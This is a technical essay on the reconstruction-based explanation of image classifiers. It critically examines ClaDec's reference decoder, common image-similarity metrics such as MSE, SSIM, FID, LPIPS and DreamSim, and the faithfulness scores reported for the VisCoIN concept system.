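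To test whether the pictures capture what the classifier uses, Schneider and Vlachos trained new classifiers on them. One learned from ClaDec pictures and another, with the same architecture, from the reference's pictures. They did this for two kinds of classifier (VGG-11 and ResNet-10), three collections of small images and five layers, with five runs each. The results for ResNet-10 on CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs in 100 classes, were:

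| Layer, counted from the output | Pixel error, ClaDec | Pixel error, reference | New classifier's accuracy, ClaDec | New classifier's accuracy, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.071 | 38.9% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.002 | 60.2% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 60.1% | 58.3% |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 60.7% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 60.4% | 60.5% |

The reference's pictures were closer to the originals in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but the new classifier did better with the ClaDec pictures in 23 of them. The main exception was the last layer, which has one number per class. There, the reference's pictures gave better results on both CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

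These results suggest that the activations preserve information about the class while losing other details. This is not very surprising, since the classifier being explained was trained on labels and the reference was not. The test also evaluates each picture as a whole, so it can't show that the classifier uses any particular detail.

For the 2022 version, Schneider and Vlachos also ran a user study with 59 people, most of whom knew nothing about deep learning. Each participant compared five clothing images with their ClaDec reconstructions and described in their own words what the AI had kept and changed. Of the 295 answers, 66% mentioned the overall shape, usually as something preserved, 29% colour or grey tone, 24% pattern or texture, and 15% a logo or brand name. Schneider and Vlachos judged 98% of the answers valid, meaning they described clearly visible differences.

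The instructions mentioned overall shape, texture and grey tone, which may have prompted some of these answers. More importantly, the participants never saw the reference images, which Schneider and Vlachos left out to avoid overloading beginners. They chose a case where the reference was close to the original. The study therefore shows that people can describe how two pictures differ, but not that they can tell which differences come from the classifier.

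### Does the attribution rule work?

The rule assumes that both decoders fail in the same way when they have the same architecture. But two networks trained separately can make different mistakes. In the table, for example, the reference had a larger pixel error than ClaDec at the fifth layer from the output. A perfectly trained reference could not do worse than ClaDec, because it could adopt the classifier's weights. This reference had therefore not learned to reconstruct as well as its architecture allows.

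The opposite mistake is more serious, because the rule then attributes the decoder's error to the classifier. On Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-10's pixel error was 0.0171 at the fourth layer from the output and 0.0069 at the third. The third layer receives its input from the fourth, so it can't contain information about the image that the fourth lacks. At least 0.0102 of the error at the fourth layer must therefore come from the decoder. The reference error there was only 0.0006, so the rule would attribute the remaining 0.0165 to the classifier, and about 60% of that would be wrong. VGG-11 shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, with an error of 0.13 at the third layer from the output and 0.11 at the second.

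This is probably because the two systems learn differently. The reference's encoder learns alongside its decoder and can adapt its code to what the decoder handles well. The classifier's layers were fixed before their decoder existed, so they may hold a detail in a form that the decoder cannot easily use. The rule cannot distinguish such a detail from one that the classifier discarded.

Another experiment by Schneider and Vlachos suggests that little of the gap depends on what a classifier has learned. When the classifier had random weights, ClaDec's pixel error exceeded the reference's by 2.11, compared with 2.74 after 64 rounds of training. (These figures are on a different scale from those in the table.) Training did change the result of the accuracy test. The new classifier did worse with ClaDec pictures than with reference pictures when the original classifier's weights were random,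 and slightly better after the original classifier was fully trained.

The rule can also miss things the classifier discarded. Neither picture of the handbags showed detailed texture, so the rule gives no grounds for attributing the missing texture to the classifier, even if the classifier ignores texture too.

Two additions would make the rule safer. Researchers could train several references from different random starts and count a difference only if it is larger than the differences among the references. They could also decode an untrained copy of the network to see which differences arise without learning.

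### A reference for a diffusion decoder

Schneider and Vlachos could train both decoders from scratch because their images were small. A large pretrained diffusion model has no such counterpart. It learned to generate images before anyone connected it to the explained network, and training a second one would be very expensive.

The twin could instead share the diffusion model and differ only in the components before it. A researcher would train an encoder with the explained network's architecture to reconstruct images, using some other decoder, and then freeze it. They would next train a translator of the same design for each network, using the same data and the same frozen diffusion model, and generate pictures from the same seeds. The reference would lose the unfair advantage it has in ClaDec, because neither encoder is trained together with its translator. A detail missing only from the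 explained network's picture could still be present in its activations, since one encoder's activations may be easier to translate than the other's.

Some recent work uses parts of this design. Allakhverdov and colleagues in effect use SigLIP and SigLIP2 as references for each other, with non-diffusion decoders of the same design. They argue that the decoder distorts all the reconstructions equally, which is plausible but has the same weakness as Schneider and Vlachos's assumption. *Seeing Without Seeing* proposes a reference for studies in which people imagine a picture. The researcher runs the same generator on recordings made while the same people look at pictures, and treats the result as an upper bound.

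*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides a lower and an upper reference score for brain decoders that use diffusion. The lower score comes from training the translation on random numbers instead of brain data, and the upper score comes from giving the generator the true latent features. The lower score was surprisingly high and the upper surprisingly low, so the brain data could make little difference. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) similarly attributes the realism of recent text-guided reconstructions mainly to the generator prior and to recognition of the image's category.

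Mayo and colleagues also compressed about 14,000 brain measurements into 50 numbers before decoding them into images. One decoder, Brain-Diffuser, kept 89% of its original score for pixel correlation and between 75% and 100% on three other measures of similarity. The same test would work for a classifier. If a picture generated from 50 numbers is almost as close to the photograph as one generated from 100,000 activations, most of the information in the activations has little effect on the picture.

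## What do reconstruction error and perceptual similarity measure?

The error budget works with any distance between two images, but its results depend on which distance the researcher picks. A regenerated bird can be far from its photograph pixel by pixel and still look much the same to a person, or be close and look different. Of the five most common scores, mean squared error, SSIM, LPIPS and DreamSim compare each reconstruction with its own original, while FID compares a set of reconstructions with a set of photographs.

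### Comparing pixels

The mean squared error is

MSE(x, x̃) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)²

where n is the number of pixel values. PSNR expresses the same quantity in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(R² / MSE)

where R is the range of the pixel values, and higher is better. Neither formula has anything in it that someone fitted to data. Both give every pixel the same weight, whatever it depicts.

Small details therefore count for very little. Suppose a bird's red eye covers 12 by 12 pixels of a 256 by 256 image, and the reconstruction turns it black. On a scale from −1 to 1, the red value of those pixels drops from 1 to −1 while green and blue stay at −1, so

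MSE = (144 / 65,536) × (4 / 3) ≈ 0.003

Losing the colour of a bird's eye would add only as much reconstruction error as brightening the whole image by less than 3% of the pixel range. The bird reconstructions by Parekh and colleagues have an average error of 0.161, and the lost eye colour would make up less than 2% of that. Yet a classifier might identify a bronzed cowbird largely by its red eye.

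SSIM, the structural similarity index, is also a hand-designed formula. It compares small windows of the two images by their brightness, contrast and pattern. *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* (2025) gives it as

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [ (μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂) ]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the windows' mean values, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, σ₁₂ their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that keep the division stable. Identical windows score 1. Some researchers compute SSIM from brightness alone, as Blau and Michaeli (2017) did in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*. A change of eye colour that leaves the brightness alone then has no effect on the score.

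PSNR and SSIM penalise misalignment heavily. *MS-GS* (2025) tested both on images shifted by a few pixels, and the scores fell steeply. A reconstruction that places a bird slightly too far to the left can easily score worse than one that gives the bird the wrong eye colour.

### Why the lowest squared error favours blur

A decoder that receives only the activations h has to settle on some picture a without knowing which of the possible originals it came from. Its expected error splits into two parts:

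E[ ‖x − a‖² | h ] = E[ ‖x − m‖² | h ] + ‖a − m‖², with m = E[x | h]

The decoder can't change the first part, but it can bring the second to zero by returning m, the average of all the images that could have produced h. If a ring on a bird's leg could sit at any of several heights, m shows a faint smear along the leg. No bird looks like that, but the smear has a lower average error than any sharply drawn ring.

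A decoder that draws one of the possible images, x̃, at random has twice this minimum error. Expanding the square shows why:

E‖x − x̃‖² = E‖x − m‖² + E‖x̃ − m‖² − 2 E[(x − m)·(x̃ − m)]

The last term is zero because, given h, the two images are independent and have the same mean m. The other two terms are equal because both images come from the same distribution.

In the two-pixel example with an activation of 1, the averaging decoder's error on the second pixel is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The sampling decoder's error is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, the probability that it draws the wrong colour. A decoder that always returned the most likely image would produce sharp images and be wrong in 10% of cases, for an error of 0.10.

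### Accuracy against realism

Blau and Michaeli prove that this conflict is general. They separate distortion, the average distance between each image and its own reconstruction, from perceptual quality, which is how closely the distribution of all reconstructions matches the distribution of real images. To make the second idea concrete, they imagine a judge who sees one image and has to guess whether it is real. The best possible judge is right with probability

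½ + ½ TV(p, p̃)

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions give to each image. If the distributions are identical, the judge can only toss a coin. For the two-pixel example this gives:

| Decoder returns | Expected squared error, second pixel | Best judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| The average image | 0.09 | 100% |
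| The most likely image | 0.10 | 55% |
| A random possible image | 0.18 | 50% |

The decoder in the middle row is probably the most dangerous to use in an explanation. Its error is close to the minimum and each of its pictures looks real, but it never produces (1, 0) or (0, 1). With photographs, such a decoder would replace every unusual bird with a typical one, and a viewer couldn't detect this from any single picture.

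The theorem covers every paired distance, including SSIM and distances between network features. As the permitted distortion falls, the best attainable realism can only stay the same or get worse. For squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) quotes an exact curve for this case, which Freirich and colleagues derived in 2021:

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)², for P between 0 and P*

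Here P is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the distributions of reconstructions and real images, roughly how far one would have to move the first to turn it into the second. D* is the minimum error, and P* is the distance for the averaging decoder. Reducing blur adds little error at first. In the two-pixel example, where D* is 0.09 and P* is 0.3, halving the distance to 0.15 raises the error to 0.1125, and removing the rest raises it to 0.18.

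Blau and Michaeli also plotted 16 algorithms that enlarge small photographs fourfold. None combined very low distortion with very high realism, and among the best, those that did better on one did worse on the other. An algorithm far from the limit can still improve on both, so a better generator may well produce pictures that are both sharper and more accurate. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, add a third quantity, the error rate of a classifier that labels the restored images, and prove that the three cannot all be minimized at once. People who explain classifiers usually want a picture that resembles the photograph, looks real and gets the right label.

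### FID and shuffled reconstructions

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, is a practical measure of realism. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it. The researcher runs both sets of images through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and records the features from its last pooling layer. The method summarises each set by the mean m and the covariance C of these features, treats them as Gaussian, and computes

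FID = ‖m − m̃‖² + Tr( C + C̃ − 2(C C̃)^½ )

The original FID experiments used 50,000 generated images to compute each value. FID uses features from a network trained on ImageNet's labels, but it was not itself fitted to human judgements. It compares only the mean and covariance of those features, so it doesn't reflect other aspects of their distribution or anything the features leave out.

FID also doesn't depend on which reconstruction is paired with which photograph. If we randomly shuffle the reconstructions of 10,000 photographs, so that the cowbird's photograph is now paired with a gull, the set of reconstructions stays the same. So m̃, C̃ and FID don't change, but the paired distances get much worse. In the two-pixel example with the sampling decoder, shuffling raises the squared error summed over both pixels from 0.18 to 1, while the distribution of reconstructions matches the data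 perfectly both times. Even the original photographs, submitted in the wrong order, would get an FID of zero, so FID can be low when every reconstruction is wrong.

Khungurn, Seripanitkarn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality*, trained three autoencoders with diffusion decoders on small colour photographs. One failed to reproduce many of its inputs and had a PSNR of 15.5 decibels. Another reached 27.1 decibels, with roughly a fourteenth of the squared error. One widely used FID program nevertheless gave the failed model the better (lower) score, 5.16 against 5.81. A second program gave the failed model the worse score, 4.77 against 3.93. FID values are hard to compare unless they come from the same program.

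Paired scores, which compare each reconstruction with its original, can also improve while FID worsens. When Du and colleagues trained their decoder on random subsets of encoder layers, its PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS on ordinary validation photographs all improved, but its FID rose from 0.18 to 0.42. The paired scores are the relevant ones for an explanation of a particular photograph.

### LPIPS and DreamSim

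LPIPS and DreamSim keep the pairing but try to weight differences as people do. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, defined LPIPS as

d(x, x̃) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ^l_{hw} − ỹ^l_{hw}) ‖²

LPIPS passes the original image and the reconstruction through a pretrained network such as AlexNet or VGG. Layer l produces a vector of activations at each position in an H_l by W_l grid. LPIPS scales each vector to unit length, which gives ŷ for the original and ỹ for the reconstruction. It then subtracts one from the other, multiplies each activation's difference by a weight from w_l, squares the results and adds them up. Finally, it averages these sums over positions and adds the averages across layers.

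In LPIPS, only the weights come from human judgements, and the usual version with VGG has 1,472 of them. Zhang and colleagues showed people a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two altered versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. The alterations included noise, blur, colour shifts, compression and the typical errors of image-processing networks. People took about three seconds per answer. The researchers chose small patches to keep the judgements on low-level appearance rather than on what the picture shows.

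Averaged over six test sets, the networks' features agreed with people's answers in 67% to 69% of cases before any fitting. Squared error and SSIM both agreed in about 63%, and guessing would give 50%. On the outputs of real image-processing algorithms, fitting the weights added at most 1.5 percentage points. A metric can in principle score higher than 73.9%, the rate at which people agreed with one another. If four out of five people choose the same patch, a metric that picks the popular answer scores 80%, whereas a single person scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% on average.

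*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduced a metric that compares whole images. Fu and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate sets of three related pictures that differ in things like pose, layout and the number of objects. People chose which of two pictures was closer to the third. Fu and colleagues kept about 20,000 sets on which at least six people agreed unanimously, and used them to adjust the combined features of three large vision models (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP). DreamSim's distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors.

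DreamSim picks the same picture as people in 96.2% of the test sets. This can't be compared with the 67% to 69% above, because the test contains only cases on which everyone agreed. But on the same data, LPIPS did worse than the large models' unadjusted features. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether each metric rates two crops from one real texture as closer to each other than a real crop is to a generated imitation. DreamSim did so more consistently than LPIPS.

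### Shared blind spots

Both metrics use neural networks to measure distance. This is a much bigger problem for explanation than for image compression, because the thing being explained is also a neural network.

The explained network and the network used to compute LPIPS may both be VGGs trained on ImageNet. If neither responds to some difference between the photograph and the reconstruction, LPIPS will be close to zero. The reconstruction then seems faithful, although that difference would have shown what the explained network discards. Similarly, a metric that uses only the first pixel would give the two-pixel images (1, 0) and (1, 1) a distance of zero.

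The opposite mismatch, in which a metric is insensitive to something the explained network uses, is worse. Fu and colleagues found that DreamSim depends more on the foreground than on the background, and that mirroring a picture affects its results less than removing colour or shading does. Neukirch and colleagues matched one part of a classifier's activations for indigo buntings with the sky. A reconstruction with the wrong sky could still score well on DreamSim.

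Measuring similarity with a different network may not provide an independent check. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, networks with different architectures and kinds of training matched human judgments about equally often, which suggests, but does not prove, that they share many of their errors. *What Comes Next?* (2026) scored 32 image-generating systems with both DreamSim and CLIP similarity and found a correlation of −0.98, which is negative only because DreamSim measures distance rather than similarity. A strong correlation is expected because CLIP is one of DreamSim's three components, and it means that reporting both scores adds little to reporting one. The correlation was between averages for whole systems, so the two scores could still differ on a single picture.

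Better vision features make better perceptual metrics up to a point, but Fu and colleagues note that the two eventually become decorrelated, so using the strongest available vision model as the metric doesn't solve the problem either. It probably makes more sense to choose a metric whose network was trained differently from the one being explained, and to report pixel error beside it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) offers another option, a perceptual metric that solves a least-squares problem for each image. It uses no neural network or training data, so it can't inherit a trained network's blind spots, though it may have others.

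### Overall similarity and the detail that matters

Even a metric that agreed perfectly with people would measure the wrong thing, because the people in these studies judged which picture was more similar overall. A classifier may depend on a detail that barely affects overall similarity, such as the colour of a bird's eye or a small lesion in a scan. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) warns that a picture can have a low LPIPS and still fail at its task because one small, critical detail is wrong, and that CLIP similarity may miss small objects and medical abnormalities. The patch comparisons used for LPIPS came from online workers looking at ordinary photographs, so they contain no information about how much a lesion matters.

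How sensitive a metric should be to small changes depends on the use. In the tests by *MS-GS*, DreamSim scores barely changed when the image moved by a few pixels but changed steadily as patches of blur grew. DreamSim therefore suits an explanation in which the bird has only moved. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) makes a related case against PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, which image compression researchers used to detect very subtle changes. When a scene is redrawn from a slightly different angle, these scores often disagree with people's judgments of the result. But a metric that overlooks subtle changes will also miss any that the classifier depends on.

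The generator that Chowdhury and colleagues describe learned to add invisible noise that flipped a classifier's label. Deliberate changes like this could also fool a perceptual metric made from similar networks. *E-LPIPS* (2019) tries to make LPIPS more robust by applying random transformations to the images, and *LipSim* (2023) presents a provably robust metric. The risk is greatest when LPIPS is also part of the generator's training loss, because training then rewards any change that lowers the score, whether or not the picture improves. Researchers should evaluate such a generator with at least one score it was not trained on.

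### Asking about one aspect

Several recent metrics do not rely on a single overall number. *CLPIPS* (2026) criticises LPIPS for using one global scale whether a user cares about colour, composition or style, and proposes a personalised version. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) uses filters to assess geometry and colour.

In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) introduce TPIPS, a metric that takes two images and a short text naming an aspect, such as pose or lighting, and returns the images' similarity in that aspect. To train it, they showed people three generated images and asked which was the odd one out in a named aspect. They collected over a million votes on 24,342 sets of images, with about ten aspects per set, and adjusted a vision-language model to predict the votes. TPIPS agreed with people more often than the existing models tested, including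 on the outputs of 17 image-processing algorithms that were not in its training data.

A researcher could use a metric like this to test directly whether a reconstruction preserved the eye colour. However, Wang and colleagues dropped an aspect whenever three or more of the five people who judged it answered "can't tell", so the training data leave out differences that people struggle to see, and a classifier may use those differences. The researcher also has to name the aspect in advance. Many concepts have no name, and the metric doesn't measure changes in aspects that nobody thought to ask about.

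### Why there is no pass mark

None of these scores has a threshold, such as an LPIPS below 0.1, that makes a reconstruction trustworthy. The lost eye colour and the slight brightening of the whole image have the same squared error, but only the lost eye colour would ruin an explanation that depends on the eye. The averaging and sampling decoders receive identical information, but their errors differ by a factor of two. Scores also shift with the data, because plain backgrounds are easier to reproduce than foliage.

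Another difficulty with LPIPS and DreamSim is that their training data record only which of two pictures is closer to a reference. The scores can therefore rank pictures, but no particular score marks a picture as close enough. Researchers have also measured when people stop noticing a difference, and that point could serve as a threshold for human vision. The classifier might still respond quite differently to two pictures that people cannot tell apart.

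A score is easier to interpret when compared with a baseline such as the generator floor. Shuffling provides another baseline, the distance when reconstructions are paired with the wrong photographs. It is most informative within a class, for example when each photograph of a cowbird is paired with the reconstruction of a different cowbird. If the distance hardly changes, the reconstructions show what cowbirds look like but little about the individual photographs. In the two-pixel example, shuffling among images with the same activation leaves the error on the second pixel at 0.18, which correctly indicates that this pixel's reconstructed value gives no information about the original beyond what the activation implies.

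Blau and Michaeli recommend always reporting a paired score together with one that measures realism, and Khungurn and colleagues found that they needed PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID together. For a picture that is supposed to explain a feature, the error in the part of the image at issue belongs beside them:

MSE_M = Σ mᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² / Σ mᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 for pixel values inside the region and 0 elsewhere. For the eye that turned black, the error over the whole image is 0.003 and the error within the eye is 1.33, a third of the largest possible value. If the bird has moved, the researcher has to find the eye in both pictures before comparing them. It is often simpler to measure the attribute itself, for example by recording the eye colour in each photograph and in its reconstruction and reporting how often the two agree. An average over the test set is not enough if readers will look at individual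 pictures, so each picture on display should come with its own figures.

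## Does a closer reconstruction make a concept explanation more faithful?

A low LPIPS suggests that a regenerated bird looks much like the photographed one, but the concepts used to generate it may still have little to do with how the classifier labels it. Parekh and colleagues report both LPIPS and faithfulness scores for VisCoIN, their system for drawing a classifier's concepts with a GAN. When they trained it without a reward for preserving the classifier's answer, its pictures were closest to the photographs, but its faithfulness score was almost zero. Adding that reward raised the faithfulness score and made the pictures less like the photographs.

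### How VisCoIN works

VisCoIN starts from two finished networks that stay frozen throughout. One is the classifier f, usually a ResNet50, and the other is StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN that can learn from fairly small image collections. The bird GAN never saw species labels, so it has to get any information about the species from VisCoIN. Parekh and colleagues then train three small components:

- The concept extractor takes activations from three of the ResNet50's layers and computes the concept maps, 256 for birds and for cars and 64 for faces.
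- The concept classifier, g, takes the largest value in each map and computes a weighted sum of these values for every label.
- The translator converts the concept maps into a latent code for the GAN.

The concept classifier, g, is a new classifier that imitates the original ResNet50, f. It labels 79.44% of the bird test photographs correctly, against 80.56% for the ResNet50. The concepts and their weights therefore explain g exactly but f only approximately. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about concept dictionaries in general. A concept's computed contribution is to the predictor rebuilt from the dictionary, which may differ from the original.

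The three components train together on one loss:

L = α CE(g(x), f(x)) + ‖x̃ − x‖² + ‖x̃ − x‖₁ + β LPIPS(x̃, x) + γ CE(f(x̃), f(x)) + regularisation

CE is the cross-entropy, which penalises differences between two sets of label probabilities. The α term trains g to match f. The next three terms measure the difference between the reconstruction x̃ and the photograph x, using squared pixel error, absolute pixel error and LPIPS. The γ term, the reconstruction-classification loss, compares the original classifier's outputs for the reconstruction and the photograph. The regularisation keeps most concepts inactive on any one image, encourages different concepts to depend on different activations, and keeps the latent code near the GAN's average code. For birds, α is 0.5, β is 3 and γ is 0.1.

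None of these terms needs a human label, so half of every training batch can consist of images that the GAN made itself.

To choose which concepts to show for a photograph, Parekh and colleagues compute each concept's relevance to the predicted label c:

s_k = p_k W_kc,  r_k = s_k / max |s_j|

Here p_k is the largest value in concept k's map, W_kc is the concept's weight for that label, and the maximum runs over all concepts. They then strengthen the relevant concepts one at a time, as with the cowbird's red eye.

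### The faithfulness and consistency scores

For the faithfulness score, Parekh and colleagues set every concept with a relevance above a threshold τ to zero and generate the image again. If x̃₀ is the new image, the score is the drop in the probability of the predicted label:

FF = g(x̃)_c − g(x̃₀)_c

The reported score is the median over 1,000 test photographs. Both images go back through the ResNet50's layers, the concept extractor and the concept classifier. Running the images through the model again makes the score informative, because setting the same concepts to zero inside g would lower the label's weighted sum by construction and therefore test nothing.

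The consistency score measures whether a concept changes different images in the same way. For each concept, Parekh and colleagues take the 100 photographs that activate it most and generate two images from each, one with the concept's activation set to zero and one with it set to twice its maximum. They train a simple classifier on the ResNet50's intermediate activations to separate the two groups, then test it on images made from other photographs, where guessing would be right half the time.

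Neither score reflects that the edit in the two-pixel example usually also flips a pixel the network never uses. The network's output still changes completely, so the faithfulness score is at its maximum, and the two groups of images are perfectly separable.

### The comparison with FLINT and FLAEM

FLINT, which some of the same researchers published in 2021, and FLAEM, from 2022, also learn concepts without labels and rebuild the image from them. Their decoders are ordinary networks that learn only to minimise pixel error. On the bird photographs, the results were:

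| | VisCoIN | FLINT | FLAEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the concept classifier | 79.44% | 77.2% | 51.76% |
| Mean squared error | 0.161 | 0.113 | 0.217 |
| LPIPS | 0.545 | 0.712 | 0.75 |
| FID | 15.85 | 53.16 | 51.15 |
| Faithfulness, τ = 0.2 | 0.146 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| Consistency | 85.0% | 72.6% | 55.6% |

FLINT has the lowest squared error, which is expected because its decoder learns to return something close to an average. VisCoIN trains on LPIPS, so part of its lead on that score is also expected. In the table, better LPIPS and FID scores seem to go with more faithful concepts.

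That pattern does not hold for photographs of faces, which the classifiers label as young or old. VisCoIN again had the closest reconstructions, with an LPIPS of 0.405 against 0.533 for FLINT and 0.688 for FLAEM. At τ = 0.2, however, FLINT scored higher on faithfulness than VisCoIN, 0.201 to 0.171. At τ = 0.4, FLAEM had the highest faithfulness score even though its reconstructions were the worst of the three.

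The large gap on birds probably has a simpler cause than better concepts. Because a probability can't fall below zero, the drop can't be larger than the starting value:

FF ≤ g(x̃)_c

FLINT's concept classifier correctly labels 77.2% of bird photographs but only 4.5% of FLINT's own reconstructions. For most birds, the predicted species' probability is probably already near zero before a concept is removed, so removing one can barely lower it. With only two labels, as for faces, each label keeps a substantial probability even when the reconstruction is poor. On small greyscale pictures of clothing, which an ordinary decoder can also reconstruct recognisably, FLINT scored 0.688 at τ = 0.2 and a version of VisCoIN with a variational autoencoder scored 0.693.

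Parekh and colleagues report only the absolute drop in probability. Dividing the drop by the starting probability, g(x̃)_c, would account for differences in where systems start. For example, if removing the relevant concepts takes one system from 0.04 to 0.004 and another from 0.60 to 0.45, the second has the larger drop, 0.15 against 0.036. But it loses only a quarter of its starting probability, while the first loses nine tenths.

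They also ran the test in reverse, starting with every concept at zero and restoring the most active ones step by step. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.407 for VisCoIN and 0.042 for FLINT. With all concepts restored, accuracy on the generated images was 58% for VisCoIN and 4.5% for FLINT. If the area is on a scale where constant perfect accuracy gives 1, VisCoIN's area was 70% of what it would have been with accuracy at its final level throughout, and FLINT's was 93%. The difference between the systems therefore comes mostly from how recognisable their reconstructions are.

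Another problem is that the same threshold removes different numbers of concepts from the two methods. VisCoIN has on average 27.1 concepts per species with an average relevance above 0.2, and FLINT has 10.2, so the test probably removes more from VisCoIN. Parekh and colleagues also compared removing VisCoIN's relevant concepts with removing an equal number of its concepts at random. Random removal lowered the probability by only 0.007, compared with 0.146 for the relevant concepts. VisCoIN's relevance scores therefore carry information, although many of the randomly chosen concepts may have been barely active already.

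### Changing the weight on the classifier's answer

The comparison with FLINT changes the decoder, the losses and the concepts all at once. A more informative experiment keeps VisCoIN's design fixed and varies only γ, the weight on preserving the classifier's answer. For birds, with τ = 0.2, Parekh and colleagues found:

| γ | LPIPS | Mean squared error | Faithfulness | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
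| 0 | 0.52 | 0.142 | 0.001 | 13.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.161 | 0.146 | 15.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.607 | 0.192 | 0.236 | 8.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.209 | 0.24 | 11.54 |

The closest reconstructions, at γ = 0, have a faithfulness score of almost zero. Each increase in γ raises the score but makes both measures of likeness worse. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 adds only 0.004 to the score, while LPIPS keeps getting worse. Schneider and Vlachos found a similar trade-off in ClaDec.

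Parekh and colleagues chose γ = 0.1 for their published bird pictures because viewers have to recognise the photograph in the reconstruction. At γ = 0.2, the faithfulness score was about 60% higher, but the reconstructions were noticeably worse.

Their explanation of the trade-off is a reason not to take the score at face value. They suggest that a higher γ may push the generator to add spurious features that the classifier picks up, which makes the image less like the photograph. The regenerated bird could then get the right label while still looking quite different from the original. Removing the concepts would remove the added features and lower the label's probability, so the score would rise even if those features were never in the photograph.

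There are at least two less worrying explanations. One is limited capacity. The concept maps and the additional code that VisCoIN passes to the generator have a fixed size, so using more of that capacity for the small details that separate one species from another leaves less for the background and the pose. The species details might then be correct, and the picture would differ from the photograph only in ways that matter little to the classifier. VisCoIN's results are compatible with this, since LPIPS improved steadily as the number of concepts rose from 64 to 512. Raising the number of concepts and γ together would test this directly, because a trade-off caused by limited capacity should shrink.

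The other explanation is the upper limit on the drop. At γ = 0 nothing trains the generator to draw birds that the classifier can identify, so the classifier may have given the predicted species little probability in the reconstructions. If so, the jump from 0.001 to 0.146 mostly reflects the classifier beginning to recognise the pictures, and the concepts could have been just as relevant before. The classifier's accuracy on reconstructions at each value of γ would settle this, but Parekh and colleagues report it only for the finished system.

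All three effects may contribute, and the score cannot separate them. The score also depends on the same network that guided the training. The γ term rewards images that f classifies correctly, and g computes the score using f's hidden layers. A feature that exploits some quirk of the ResNet50 would probably improve both the γ term and the score.

Running a separately trained bird classifier on the same images would show whether another network also associates the added details with the species. If it didn't, the details could still affect the ResNet50's output, since the ResNet50 may use patterns that other networks don't. But a detail that the generator invented can't be the reason for the ResNet50's answer on the photograph, however strongly the ResNet50 responds to it.

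Even with the γ term, the concept classifier's accuracy falls from 79.44% on bird photographs to 58% on their reconstructions, so more than a quarter of the correctly labelled photographs become wrongly labelled before anyone edits a concept. An edit to one of these reconstructions starts from a picture that the classifier already assigns to another species. Researchers should say which of the pictures they show are affected, or choose only photographs whose reconstruction keeps its label.

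### Better FID from worse reconstructions

FID did not follow either likeness or faithfulness in this experiment. It was best at γ = 0.2, where LPIPS was clearly worse than at 0.1. Parekh and colleagues also varied the number of concepts, the other loss weights and several components of the bird system. Eleven of the variants with the same ResNet50 had a worse LPIPS than the finished system, and ten of those had a better FID. For example, with 64 concepts instead of 256, LPIPS worsened from 0.545 to 0.624 while FID improved from 15.85 to 6.3.

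When the translator has less information about a photograph, the generator probably determines more of the image, and it produces natural-looking birds anyway. The GAN generating random birds on its own has an FID of about 9.4, which is better than that of the finished system's reconstructions, although the two figures may come from different sets of images. Selecting a concept system by FID could therefore favour one that conveys less about the input.

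### Likeness that comes from outside the concepts

VisCoIN's reconstructions resemble the original images partly because of its helper code, which Parekh and colleagues call a supporting representation. StyleGAN2 builds each picture from 14 style vectors, which together control everything from overall layout to fine detail. The concepts determine nine of them, and the helper code determines the first three and the last two. The concept classifier doesn't use the helper code, and nobody interprets it.

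Without the helper code, the squared error on birds rises from 0.161 to 0.187 and LPIPS from 0.545 to 0.584. Doubling the number of concepts to 512 reverses less than half of the increase in either measure. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not match the best GAN reconstructions without compromising the part of the system that makes it interpretable.

The helper code also limits what an edit can show, because it stays fixed when a concept changes, so the parts of the picture it controls change little. For instance, if a concept responds partly to the bird's overall pose, the edited picture may hardly show that link. Any species information in the helper code also stays in the picture when the relevant concepts are set to zero, which could make the faithfulness score too low.

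Diffusion models can have a similar second channel. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, predicted medical concepts directly from the latent codes of images. On photographs of skin lesions, StyleGAN codes worked better than codes from a diffusion autoencoder, which rebuilds an image from both a code and a noise input. The researchers suspect that the noise holds some of the information needed to predict the concepts. The two kinds of code may also differ in how easy they are to use. Even so, an excellent reconstruction from the code and noise together does not guarantee that the code alone is complete.

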